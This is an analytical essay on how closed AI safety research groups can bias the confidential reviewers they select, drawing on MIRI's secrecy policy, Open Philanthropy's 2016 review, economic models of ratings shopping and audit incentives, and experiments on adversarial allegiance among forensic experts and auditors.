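# How Research Groups Capture the Critics They Choose: Evidence on Confidential Review of AI Safety Work

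## How a closed research group gets outside criticism, and how the critic can be captured

Confidential review is criticism by people who receive non-public material and must not disclose it. Grant-makers, companies and government laboratories rely on it. It matters most for a closed research group, which withholds much of its work from the public. Only people the group admits can criticize the withheld work, and the group cares about what they conclude.

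Several groups in AI safety (the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm) work this way. Outsiders often most want to judge a group's research agenda, which sets out the problems it plans to work on, its methods, and its argument for why solving those problems would achieve its aim. A flaw in that argument can waste years, because it is hard to tell good work on the wrong problem from good work on the right one.

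### Why a safety group closes its work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does mathematical research on AI safety, chose in 2018 to keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* gives several reasons. An insight into how to build controllable AI might also help others build more powerful AI, and nobody could tell in advance which insights would. Researchers who worried about this shied away from promising ideas, and said they thought more freely in private. MIRI also wanted to spare them the pressure of justifying their intuitions to wide audiences. This last reason is awkward, because justifying intuitions to a sceptical audience is a large part of criticism.

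A group with secrets has a reason to share them with few people, because each additional person makes a leak more likely. *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), the secrecy rules of the AI safety company Conjecture, gives an example. If each of 30 people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do so is about 21 per cent; at 90 per cent each, it is 4 per cent. The calculation assumes that people leak independently of one another, but it applies to reviewers as much as to staff. Under the policy, members of a secret project may propose a newcomer, and an "infohazard coordinator" holds a final veto. Ideally, outsiders should not even know how many secret projects exist, which makes it hard for them to ask to review one. Conjecture did plan to consult outside "trusted sources", and it drew up the list of candidates itself, but their task was to approve or block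 the publication of private work, not to judge the quality of the research.

AI companies have more familiar reasons for secrecy. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside inspection of the leading AI companies but accept that those companies have legitimate secrets, such as intellectual property and security details. They add that in biosecurity, even the questions and answer keys of a safety test may be too dangerous to publish widely.

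These are respectable reasons, and a group can hold them without wanting to escape criticism, but they still leave the group choosing its critics. MIRI listed the loss of feedback from visitors and outside researchers among the drawbacks of its policy, and expected to bear that loss in full. It kept the option of deciding which groups would see each finding. It also said it might share unfinished work with a project that had a commitment to the common good, adequate care about security, and "a large professed interest in deconfusion research". Deconfusion was MIRI's name for its own style of work, so a reader who thought that style a mistake would probably not have qualified.

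### A confidential review in practice

The best-documented review of a safety agenda took place in 2016, before MIRI made most of its research private. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, was deciding how much money to give MIRI and found its work unusually hard to evaluate. The agenda, called Agent Foundations, was a theoretical study of how a highly reliable reasoning machine could work. One of its research problems was how such a machine should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it lacks the time to prove.

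MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy, favoring work by newer staff at the funder's request. The funder recruited four of its own technical advisers and eight outsiders, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, as reviewers. Two advisers read each of the four written papers. Two outsiders read each of three papers, but only one read the fourth because the funder struggled to find anyone with the right background. MIRI had not written up the fifth result and asked the funder to keep it confidential, so no outsider reviewed it. Daniel Dewey, a member of the funder's staff, and Paul Christiano, one of the advisers, heard it presented in person and wrote reviews. In its email about the process, the funder listed it as "Secret result (only Paul and Daniel)".

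*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), by Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reprints that email. The funder wanted outsiders to judge whether the argument was reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and whether they improved understanding of their subject. It told MIRI that it would not look to outsiders for a view on whether the work reduced the risk from AI. It left that question, and so the assessment of the agenda itself, to advisers from its own circle. They had to say how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, leaving its merit aside, and then how much additional results of the same kind would help with AI risk.

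Three of the funder's staff then spent a day with the advisers discussing what they had read. The public got anonymised reviews of the three published papers and a summary page, which MIRI staff had read before it appeared. The funder concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and compared its output to one to three years' work by a bright but unsupervised graduate student. It gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered.

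MIRI chose neither the general panel nor the questions for Open Philanthropy's review, which favoured blunt criticism, but confidentiality still narrowed the review. Each written paper had three or four readers, at least one of them from outside, whereas the secret result had two readers, neither from outside. There was also a small sign that Open Philanthropy depended on MIRI. One of its listed reasons for making a grant at all was that it expected to ask MIRI staff for substantially more of their time in future.

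### Two routes to capture

A reviewer is captured when their judgement shifts towards the interests of the party under review, whether or not they know it. The reviewer can be one person or a panel, and the distinction matters because a panel's judgement can shift even if no member's does.

A closed group can capture its critics through the selection effect, the bias that comes from who is chosen to review, even if every reviewer is sincere. Suppose ten people are competent to judge a secret research agenda. Four think its central argument holds and six think it fails. The group invites three of the four. A foundation pays them in advance, they will never deal with the group again, and each writes what he or she believes. All three reports are favourable. If the three had been chosen at random from the ten, the chance of three favourable reports would have been one in thirty.

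The other route is access dependence, a reviewer's need for future invitations, data, fees or contacts that the reviewed group can withdraw. Suppose one of the same ten people is chosen by lot, and she is a sceptic. Her own research needs the group's unpublished data, and every January the group decides whether to renew her access. If she didn't depend on the group, she would write that the argument fails. Instead she writes that one step needs further support, although no one has asked her to soften her review.

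Each route to capture can operate without the others, so a remedy for one can leave another in place. For example, drawing reviewers by lot does not remove the pressure on a sceptic who depends on the group for data, and paying a fixed fee for a single review does not correct for a panel that already agrees with the group. In practice the routes also reinforce each other. A group that renews only its kinder reviewers will have a sympathetic panel after a few rounds, even if no reviewer ever softens a criticism.

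Brundage and colleagues describe how the organisations that now test AI companies' models depend on those companies for access. They argue that an assessor's fee should not depend on the result, but that this protection is insufficient because the assessor may still expect future work or continued access to depend on a favourable finding. They call this pressure implicit and say the resulting bias may be conscious or unconscious. They base their argument on the structure of the incentives and on other industries, and do not document a case of an assessor giving in to the pressure.

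### Three things that look like capture

Unlike bribery, capture does not require both sides to knowingly trade a benefit for a verdict. The sceptic in the example could pass any test for corruption and sincerely believe that she had merely found a more constructive way to put her point. Rules against bribery will therefore miss most cases of capture.

Honest agreement is harder to distinguish from capture. A reviewer agrees honestly if she would have reached the same verdict had a stranger picked her, paid her and left her free to publish. A reviewer chosen by the group may well meet that standard. Even then, outsiders learn very little from her agreement, because the group could have predicted it when it invited her.

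Lack of expertise also produces wrong verdicts, but they need not favour the group, since an underinformed critic may be too harsh. Before the 2016 review, MIRI predicted that readers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. But people usually acquire the missing context by spending time with the group. Christiano, the most optimistic of the four advisers, had co-written a 2015 paper with MIRI researchers. Open Philanthropy suggested that his optimism might reflect a deeper understanding of the problem. That is a good explanation, and nothing in the record points to capture. However, a captured reviewer's optimism could be explained the same way, so closeness to a group doesn't show whether a reviewer is captured or better informed.

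What happened next shows how little an outsider can do with a single confidential review. In 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support to $3.75 million over three years, largely because a respected machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of "logical induction", the result that had been secret the year before. Most of the advisers' opinions still left the funder sceptical. A philosopher of science argued in a forum post, *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*, that a panel of experts should make such assessments, and asked the funder for its criteria. The funder replied that it did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning.

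In the funder's defence, it claimed only that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, and one excellent, enthusiastic reader is decent evidence for that claim. But the strength of that evidence depends on how many excellent readers the funder had consulted. If one in ten would be enthusiastic whatever the quality of the work, asking ten would turn up at least one enthusiast about 65 per cent of the time. On the grant page, the funder says that it had previously found nobody comparably qualified who was comparably excited, but it doesn't say how many people it had asked.

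### Reviewing an agenda and measuring a fact

A reviewer can test whether an AI model can break into a computer system by running the model, and an auditor who doubts a cash balance can ask the bank. People still dispute the method and scope of such checks, but a second person with the same access can repeat them. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to document their procedures well enough for someone else to repeat them. The audit experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, discussed in a later section, also depended on repeatable checks, since a second team could measure the pollution from the same factory.

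Some parts of an agenda review can be checked. In 2016 an outsider pointed out that MIRI's authors seemed not to have built a working checker for a certain class of proofs, and anyone with the paper and the code could confirm it. But whether an agenda is worth pursuing depends on whether it addresses the right problem and whether solving that problem would achieve the aim, and these questions can't be checked in the same way. One adviser doubted that a logical obstacle MIRI was studying would ever affect real systems, since these would reason by rules of thumb. Soares answered that if the rules of thumb approximate something that does not work, they probably will not work either. He traced most of the disagreement with the advisers to two forecasts about machines that nobody had built: how hard it would be to make smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning,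 and how far basic research could change which kind of powerful AI arrives first.

The advisers' strongest shared view was also a forecast. They thought the agenda was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning, the technique behind today's systems. In 2016, it could have taken up to two decades to test that view. An outside reviewer of another paper called its significance largely "a subjective question", and Soares agreed. He hoped objective judgement would become easier as MIRI built up a record of solving problems or failing to.

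Capture can influence a review most when the reviewer has to rely on her judgement. A dependent reviewer who misreports a measurement risks somebody measuring again, but if she calls a doubtful argument "promising", she may never find out that she judged it badly.

### What would count as evidence

A captured reviewer's favourable report can be identical to one an independent reviewer would write about a good agenda. Evidence of capture therefore has to come from a comparison, and when the review is secret, only someone with access can arrange the comparison.

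One comparison is with a second reviewer who independently repeats part of the first reviewer's work. This back-check is useful only if the reviewed group neither picks the second reviewer nor holds anything he needs. A single disagreement proves little, since experts often disagree. It would mean much more if the reviewers whom groups choose were consistently kinder than others reading the same material. MIRI's secret result could have provided a small test once it became public. But the funder published reviews only of papers that were already public in 2016 and kept the 2017 review private, so outsiders cannot compare the reviews.

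Another approach is to compare what the same reviewer says under different terms, such as when the review is anonymous instead of signed, or when someone other than the group pays the fee. This holds expertise and conviction fixed, which comparing two reviewers does not. Outside the laboratory, however, other things usually change along with the terms. A critic who speaks freely after leaving may have learned something new, or may have a grievance.

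The last is comparison with later events, the record that Soares hoped for. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", in the sense that its leaders no longer had enough hope to make it their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, and he still had some hope for the theory. If a confidential reviewer had called that theory sound in 2018, this outcome would not show whether she had judged it well. The news also came from MIRI itself, so outsiders would have had no outcome to compare if the group had not been candid. Earlier in 2020, Open Philanthropy had recommended a further $7.7 million for MIRI, a figure set by the pooled judgements of a committee.

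Research agendas can seldom be checked against known answers, so most of the evidence on capture comes from fields where reviewers' judgments can be, and it applies only indirectly to AI safety. Formal models come first because they show when a review is still informative even though the reviewer was chosen by, or depends on, the group under review. Laboratory experiments then give experts the same case and vary only who hired them. The Gujarat experiment changed who chose and paid real auditors, and it checked the auditors' readings. Statistical records from journals, audit firms, company boards and financial analysts cover far more reviewers with less control, and official inquiries examine the files of particular reviews that went wrong. The discussion then turns to AI companies' rules for outside reviewers, what those reviewers have reported under them, and arrangements that might keep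 a confidential critic adversarial.

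## Formal models of picked and dependent reviewers

Reviewers who score the same work disagree partly because some are consistently more generous than others, and partly by chance, since the same person might notice a different flaw on another day. A small model shows what happens when a group can choose reviewers for their generosity. Suppose experts score research agendas out of ten, and a funder supports any agenda that scores at least 5. The agenda under review deserves a 4. Each expert's score is 4, plus her personal leniency, plus noise. Across the pool of experts, leniency and noise each have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about two in three experts have a leniency between −1 and +1.

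Leniency and noise together have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and a reviewer drawn at random passes the agenda about 24 per cent of the time. If the group knows five candidates and invites the most lenient, her leniency is on average 1.16 points above the mean. That lifts her expected score just past the bar, and she passes the agenda about 55 per cent of the time, even though she is sincere and nobody has put pressure on her. Even if the group's guesses about leniency correlate with the truth at only 0.5, the candidate it thinks most lenient passes the agenda about 38 per cent of the time.

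Adding reviewers helps when they are chosen at random. The average score of three random experts reaches 5 only about 11 per cent of the time, and thirty random experts would almost never pass the agenda. But if the group invites the three most lenient of ten, their average is still about 1.07 points too high, and the agenda passes a little over half the time. Averaging cancels much of the noise, which pushes the scores in different directions, but not the leniency, which raises all of them. The thirty most lenient of a hundred experts would pass the agenda about three times in four, since almost no noise remains to pull their average below 5. A larger hand-picked panel is therefore more likely to reach the wrong verdict whenever its shared leniency exceeds the agenda's shortfall, and it will also look more thorough.

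A reader who knows how the group chose its reviewer can correct for much of this. Suppose a funder thinks an agenda is equally likely to be worth 6 or 4. A pass from a random reviewer should raise the funder's confidence in the higher value from 50 to 76 per cent, but a pass from the most lenient of five candidates should raise it only to 64. To correct for this, the funder has to know that there were five candidates and that the group could tell how lenient each was, and a closed group seldom has reason to publish either fact.

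The model also assumes that the pool of experts is right on average, which is doubtful for research agendas. People rarely spend months mastering an unusual agenda unless they find it promising, so those competent to review it may favour it before any are picked. Even a randomly chosen panel would then be lenient. The pool could also lean against the agenda if the only available experts come from a neighbouring field whose researchers consider the whole subject misguided.

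### Picking the report instead of the reviewer

A group that can't predict which reviewers will be lenient can commission several reviews and show the funder the most favourable. If three random reviewers assess the same agenda, the chance that at least one gives it a 5 is about 56 per cent, almost the same as if the group invites the most lenient of five reviewers.

Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modelled this practice in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), which deals with credit ratings, the grades that agencies give to show how likely a borrower is to repay. In their model, every agency produces an unbiased estimate, but the seller of an asset sees several ratings before the sale and discloses only the best, so the ratings that buyers see are too high on average. The seller gains more when the asset is complex, because agencies disagree more about complex assets. Disagreement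 has the same effect among the reviewers in the example. If their scores varied half as much, one random reviewer would pass the agenda about 8 per cent of the time, and the best of three about 22 per cent, so shopping would add 14 percentage points instead of 32. Skreta and Veldkamp also concluded that more competition among agencies would make the problem worse, because sellers would have more ratings to choose from.

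Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modeled agencies that may inflate ratings to win business. They found that ratings shopping makes two competing agencies less efficient than a monopolist, provided the agencies follow the same rating policy in both cases. They proposed that the seller pay before the agency proposes a rating, so that the fee doesn't depend on the rating, and that every rating an agency produces be made public.

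Both models rely on buyers who take ratings at face value. In a later version of the paper, Bolton and colleagues list the trusting nature of some investors as a separate source of trouble, alongside the agencies' wish for business and the sellers' freedom to shop. A buyer who saw one rating but knew the seller had consulted three agencies would treat the two missing ratings as bad news. Research funders are usually more sceptical than trusting investors, but that doesn't help much if they can't find out how many reviewers the group asked. A rating agency that a seller passes over can still publish an opinion based on public accounts, whereas a confidential reviewer whose report displeased the group may be unable to mention that she wrote one.

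### Why a sincere group picks people who agree with it

The models so far assume that the group wants a high score. A group that only wants to know whether its agenda is sound may still end up with much the same panel, because it has to judge whether reviewers are good, and what they say about the agenda is one of the few things it can judge them by.

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) models how readers judge newspapers, and the same reasoning applies to how groups judge reviewers. Suppose a group is 80 per cent sure that its agenda is sound. It thinks a new reviewer is equally likely to be excellent, which means right nine times in ten, or to be guessing, which means right half the time. If she calls the agenda sound, the group should raise its estimate that she is excellent from 50 to about 60 per cent. If she calls it unsound, the estimate should fall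 to about 34 per cent, because an excellent reviewer would probably have agreed with a view that is probably right. The bad review also lowers the group's confidence in its agenda from 80 to 63 per cent. But the group still concludes, without vanity or bad faith, that she is probably not the person to invite next time.

Gentzkow and Shapiro's main result is that a newspaper that wants readers to think well of it slants its reports towards what they already believe, which can leave everyone worse off, including the newspaper. A reviewer who wants the group to think her competent has the same motive to slant her review towards the group's beliefs, even if she never expects another fee. If she has only a vague doubt about the agenda, it is in her interest not to mention it.

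The slant shrinks when readers get independent evidence about what happened. If the group later learned that its agenda was unsound, its estimate of the chance that the dissenting reviewer was excellent would rise to 64 per cent, above where it started. Weather forecasters get such evidence every day, but the advisers who doubted MIRI's agenda in 2016 could not expect any for years.

Consulting someone biased can also be rational. The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that, under some reasonable conditions, a rational person relying on imperfect advice should prefer advisers who lean her way, even when their advice is no easier to get than anyone else's, because an objection from such an adviser is stronger evidence than one from a neutral adviser. In the earlier example of an agenda worth either 6 or 4, suppose the group is 80 per cent confident that it is worth 6 and will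 abandon it only if that confidence falls below 50 per cent. A rejection from a random reviewer lowers it to about 56 per cent, so the group carries on whatever the reviewer writes. A rejection from the most lenient of five reviewers lowers it to about 24 per cent, and the group stops. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this logic to foreign policy, where an unexpected warning from an adviser known to favour a plan can alert a leader to dangers that a neutral adviser's warning would not.

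This argument supports using a friendly reviewer, but only for people who would hear about a rejection. The lenient reviewer in the example passes 55 per cent of the bad agendas she reads, so her approval is weak evidence that an agenda is good, and nearly all her value comes from her rejections. The group hears about these, but a funder who sees only the reports the group releases may never do so. Inviting her can therefore be sensible for the group but nearly useless to the funder.

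Calvert's argument also holds only if the friendly reviewer would object to a bad enough agenda. In the example she would, because leniency only shifts her score and her errors are independent of the group's. But a reviewer may agree with the group because she shares a mistaken premise, such as that a certain kind of theory will still apply to machines that don't exist yet. She would then approve the agenda no matter how wrong that premise is, and her approval would add no information to the group's own opinion.

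### What a critic who disagrees will do

Both arguments for like-minded reviewers assume that the reviewer will make the effort. Reading a hard agenda closely takes weeks, and a reviewer who expects to agree with it has little reason to spend that time. Che and Kartik (2009) examined this problem in *Opinions as Incentives*, using a model in which a decision maker consults an adviser. Both want the decision to match some unknown fact about the world, and each one's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and that fact. They differ only in what they expect the fact to be. The harder the adviser works, the more likely she is to find evidence. She can hide evidence but can't forge it, and her pay doesn't depend on what she reports.

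Suppose a group must decide how many researchers to put on a project. It expects the right number to be seven, and its critic expects five. Any evidence gets the same weight as prior expectations in each party's final opinion, and loss is the square of the error. Without evidence, the group assigns seven people, which the critic thinks is two too many, a loss of 4. With evidence, both move halfway towards it, so the gap between them shrinks to one, a loss of 1. Finding evidence is therefore worth 3 to the critic because it will bring the group closer to her view. If each party's uncertainty about the right number has a standard deviation of 1, and so does the error in the evidence, finding it is worth another 0.5 because it makes the decision more accurate. A like-minded adviser gains only the 0.5, so the critic, who gains 3.5, has seven times as much reason to look for evidence.

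Che and Kartik call this the persuasion motive, and add another that operates when the critic can withhold what she finds. The decision maker knows that a critic who reports nothing may be hiding something inconvenient, and so leans away from her opinion. She works even harder to avoid that penalty.

Her reader has reason to be suspicious, because a critic does hide evidence. In the example, she would withhold evidence that moderately favours the project but reveal evidence that strongly favours it, since that would change her own mind too. By the group's estimate, she might conceal up to about half of what she finds. A like-minded adviser conceals nothing, so the group must choose between a critic who searches harder and an ally who tells it everything. If effort were fixed, the best adviser would share the group's opinion exactly, but Che and Kartik prove that when effort can vary, some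 adviser with a different opinion is always better than a perfectly like-minded one.

The theorem gives only limited support for choosing fierce opponents. Its proof shows that a slight disagreement adds almost no concealment and noticeably raises effort, but not that a larger disagreement is better still. The kind of disagreement also matters. An adviser who shares the group's opinion of the facts but wants a different outcome conceals evidence just as a dissenter does, but she has no persuasion motive, because she doesn't expect the evidence to change the group's mind. A slight difference of that kind need not help at all. For a closed group, this favours a critic who wants AI to be safe and doubts the agenda over a rival who wants the group's funding. Che and Kartik also found that letting the adviser make the decision can weaken her effort, because she no longer has anyone to persuade.

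A reviewer's honesty can also depend on who else is on the panel. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned but less informed adviser, a better informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, a leader who starts with both may do best to drop the aligned adviser, because that keeps the informed one truthful. Adding a friendly reviewer to balance a hostile one can therefore make the hostile one less honest.

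This carries over well to research agendas when the group can check the evidence for itself. A critic can show the group a broken step in a proof, but if she thinks the whole approach addresses the wrong problem, she has mostly argument to offer, which the group can attribute to her known opinions. Che and Kartik argue that their main results also hold for other ways of distorting the evidence, but in every version the decision maker wants to get the decision right. A group that wants a review to satisfy a funder has no use for the critic's extra effort, since anything she finds can only hurt the group.

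### What candour costs a reviewer who hopes to return

The adviser in Che and Kartik's model has nothing to lose by speaking, but most reviewers would like to be asked again. In 1981 Linda DeAngelo, an accounting scholar, defined the quality of an audit as the chance that an auditor both discovers a problem and reports it, and she analyzed how the prospect of future business affects the reporting. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing*, set out her argument and dispute parts of it.

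The argument starts from the cost of learning how a company works, which makes an auditor's first year with a client more expensive than later years. Audit firms competing for a new client will therefore bid less than the first year costs them and plan to recover the loss from later fees. Economists call those later excess earnings quasi-rents. They are specific to that client, so the auditor loses them if the client dismisses her.

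Suppose each later round of work earns a reviewer a profit of 1, and her discount factor is 0.8, so a round next year is worth 0.8 to her today and one the year after is worth 0.64. An endless series of future rounds is then worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4. Competitive bidding would have pushed her first fee 4 below her costs, so she loses money if the client dismisses her after one round. If she finds a serious flaw, and reporting it candidly raises the chance of dismissal by 30 percentage points, candour costs her an expected 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which is more than her profit from a round of work.

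The figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If candour raised the risk of being dropped by only 10 points, a candid reviewer would lose 0.4. At the original 30 points, a reviewer with just two rounds left would lose about 0.43. A reviewer who will never come back loses nothing. But a reviewer responds to the risk she believes she is running, so a group that would never drop a critic may still get softened reviews from someone who doesn't know that.

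Simunic and Stein called DeAngelo's argument mechanistic, and objected that nobody had yet demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. A learning curve is easier to believe in for research agendas, as MIRI's 2016 warning about its readers' lack of context suggests. The assumption of competitive bidding fits badly, since groups mostly invite reviewers rather than hold auctions. But bidding explains only why the first fee is low. A reviewer who needs the group's unpublished data for her own research has something to lose however she was chosen, and access to that data may be worth much more to her than the fee.

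### Reputation when the review stays secret

DeAngelo argued that an auditor's other clients give it a reason not to give in to any one of them. An auditor who covers up for one client risks losing the others if anyone finds out, and she described the future earnings from those others as a "collateral bond" against cheating. Large firms have more to lose, so she expected them to be more independent. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, likewise treated quasi-rents as the private safeguard of good auditing, and considered it key that an auditor's income be spread across many clients. A reviewer whose future earnings all come from one group has no such bond.

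Suppose the reviewer has five other clients, each also worth 4 in future work, and would lose half of that total of 20 if it came out that she had softened a review. The reputational reward for candour is that she avoids the risk of this loss. The reward outweighs the 1.2 she loses by being candid only if softening has more than a 12 per cent chance of coming out. If her reports are public and other experts can check them, the chance might be 20 per cent. Softening then loses her 2 on average, so she does better to be candid. If only the group reads her report, the chance might be 2 per cent. The expected loss is then 0.2, and softening leaves her ahead by 1. At that rate she would need thirty other clients just to break even by being candid, and there are far fewer than thirty closed AI safety groups that admit outside reviewers.

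One objection is that ordinary audits are confidential too, yet auditors still have reputations to protect. Simunic and Stein report an argument that because outsiders never see an auditor's working files, credibility must depend on something they can see, such as the audit firm's name. A company's managers may want a name that investors trust, which gives the auditor some bargaining power that DeAngelo left out. But auditors have to protect that name because companies sometimes collapse publicly soon after a clean audit. Research agendas seldom fail so visibly, and even an admitted failure, like that of MIRI's private project in 2020, needn't damage the reputation of a reviewer who had approved of the theory behind it.

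Models of rating agencies give similar results. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, agencies inflate ratings more readily when they expect less damage to their reputations.

A confidential reviewer still has a reputation with the people who read her work. The group knows how harsh she was, and other groups thinking of inviting her may ask it what she was like to deal with. If they prefer gentle reviewers, concern for her reputation discourages candour. Suppose word of a harsh review makes each of her five other clients 5 percentage points more likely to drop her. That adds 1.0 to her expected loss from candour, raising it from 1.2 to 2.2. If those groups instead want a critic who will work to prove them wrong, as Che and Kartik's decision maker does, word of a harsh review brings her more work.

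Keeping reviews from the public is therefore less damaging than keeping them from everyone except the reviewed group. An adviser who flattered MIRI in 2016 would have risked his standing with Open Philanthropy, even though the public never saw the reviews of the secret result.

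## Laboratory experiments on reviewers who know who hired them

In a real review, whoever hires the reviewer has usually chosen her too, so a favourable report could be due to the choice of reviewer or to the effect of being hired. Experimenters can separate the two by giving many reviewers the same case and assigning each one to a client themselves. If the reports still favour the client, the choice of reviewer cannot be the reason.

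### Forensic experts who thought they had a side

American lawyers hire psychologists and psychiatrists to testify about how dangerous an offender is, and they look for experts who are likely to support their case, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. Prosecution and defence experts score offenders differently in real cases. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that field studies can't explain why, because the experts may have differed before anyone hired them.

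Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, used deception to remove the lawyers' choice of expert. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offender files (four, all from real past cases, according to Big Think), and led some to believe they were consulting for the defence and others for the prosecution. The experts scored each offender on two standard instruments. The Static-99R uses a fixed statistical formula to estimate the risk that a male sex offender will reoffend, while the PCL-R relies on a clinician's rating of psychopathic traits.

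Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, so about four in five prosecution experts gave the offender a higher score than the typical defence expert did. The gap was clearer on the PCL-R, which leaves more to the expert's judgement. Researchers call this tendency to favour the hiring side adversarial allegiance.

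In the reviewer model from the previous section, a gap of 0.85 standard deviations is 1.2 points. If each side accounted for half of the gap, being hired by the group would raise a randomly chosen reviewer's expected score by 0.6 points. Her chance of passing the agenda that deserved a 4 and needed a 5 would rise from 24 to 39 per cent. The group gained about as much in that example by choosing among five candidates whose leniency it could judge only roughly. These figures use the largest effect measured by Murrie and colleagues, who claimed an allegiance effect only among "some" experts.

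The experiment does not show why the experts drifted. An expert who believed a real party had hired her might have felt like part of a team or hoped for more work. Few of the experts seem to have noticed their own drift. Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores for comparison, but Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reported that this did not change how they saw themselves. Randy Otto, a forensic psychologist quoted there, summed up his profession's attitude as "it's a problem, but it's not a problem for me". In surveys, forensic evaluators admit bias in their colleagues more readily than in themselves, and name will power and introspection as remedies, according to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*.

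### Attempts to produce the effect again

Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, review two in which participants played experts judging whether a witness's statement was credible. Sauerland and colleagues produced allegiance by giving participants letters from the defence or the prosecution that argued that side's position. Arbiyah and colleagues used the same letters and case materials and found none.

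Otzipka and Volbert then ran their own preregistered experiment, committing to their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Their 159 participants were psychologists and psychology students in Germany who knew how to assess credibility. Each received a letter from the defence, the court or the alleged victim's lawyer, read an ambiguous file about suspected child sexual abuse, and rated the allegation's credibility from 0 to 100. Those working for the alleged victim's lawyer gave an average rating of about 27 and those working for the defence about 20, but the effect of the hiring party fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

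Allegiance did appear in the evidence participants chose. The researchers asked them which facts had weighed most, and scored each answer from −1, if all the facts favoured the defence, to +1, if all favoured the victim. Defence experts scored 0.19 lower than the victim's experts, a small but statistically significant difference. All the groups scored well below zero, and Otzipka and Volbert think German practice explains this. Since 1999, Germany's Federal Court of Justice has required experts to rule out alternative explanations before they call a statement credible. This default, which reviewers of research agendas don't have, may have held everyone's verdict down while the hiring party still influenced which facts they noticed.

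The null result on ratings is weaker than it looks because the study fell short of its planned 206 participants after 78 volunteers failed basic questions about the field. A larger sample might have turned the seven-point gap into a clear finding. The positive result may reflect what participants read first rather than loyalty, since the defence letter contained only the case against the witness, while the court's letter gave both sides. Both explanations have much the same consequence for a closed research group, because reviewers will usually get their introduction to its secret work from the group.

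Telling people to be balanced didn't help. Half of Otzipka and Volbert's participants used a method from intelligence analysis, in which the analyst compares each piece of evidence with each hypothesis in a grid and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The method made no significant difference to the ratings or choice of evidence. Sauerland and colleagues had also tried asking participants to consider evidence on each side and giving them alternative scenarios, but neither removed allegiance.

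### Auditors, and agents paid to be accurate

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested 139 practising auditors, who worked for one of the four largest American accounting firms and had five years' experience on average. Each read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor considering an investment in it. The auditors had to say whether the company's accounts complied with the rules.

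Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, and those working for the investor 21 per cent. The difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce one that large about four times in a hundred. When the auditors gave their own valuations, the company's auditors were again more generous, but not significantly so. The manipulation was very weak, since no client existed and nobody had to defend an opinion. The auditors also had reasons to be on guard. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. However, there was no neutral group, so the eight-point gap may overstate how much working for the company swayed its auditors, because working for a cautious investor may have made others stricter.

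The next experiment tested whether people can drop the bias when they are paid to. Moore and colleagues put 112 people, mostly young adults recruited around two universities, into groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company. The buyer and seller stated what they thought it was worth, heard advice from their agents, and then negotiated a price. Afterwards each agent wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. The researchers asked for an impartial figure and offered agents an extra $3 if theirs came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

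Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, larger than any that Murrie and colleagues found. Some agents received a flat $9, some a share of their client's gains, and some a smaller fee plus up to $10 in future business, with the client deciding how much to award. The type of pay made no significant difference to the gap.

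How agents were paid did affect what they told their clients. About half of those on a flat fee or a share of the gains endorsed the client's figure without changes, but only 17 per cent of those hoping for future business did. Two-thirds of the changes this last group suggested moved the figure further in the client's favour, so their low endorsement rate does not show that they were more independent.

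A third experiment, with another 112 people, kept the fee flat and varied how well agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them but exchanged only paperwork, and some chatted with them for a few minutes first. Sellers' agents still gave higher private valuations than buyers' agents, $16.5 million compared with $11.3 million, and closeness made no significant difference. Agents who never met their clients leaned less towards them, by $1.4 million compared with $3.5 million for the others, but this could easily have been chance. The null results for money and closeness are weak evidence, because each experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions, about nine in each, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

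### How far the bias is unconscious

Moore and colleagues conclude that conflicts of interest usually affect people's judgment without their knowledge or intention. In their account, someone who has taken a side thinks of that side's arguments more easily and adjusts her beliefs to match what she has said in public. When she later tries to be neutral, the reasons she draws on still favor that side.

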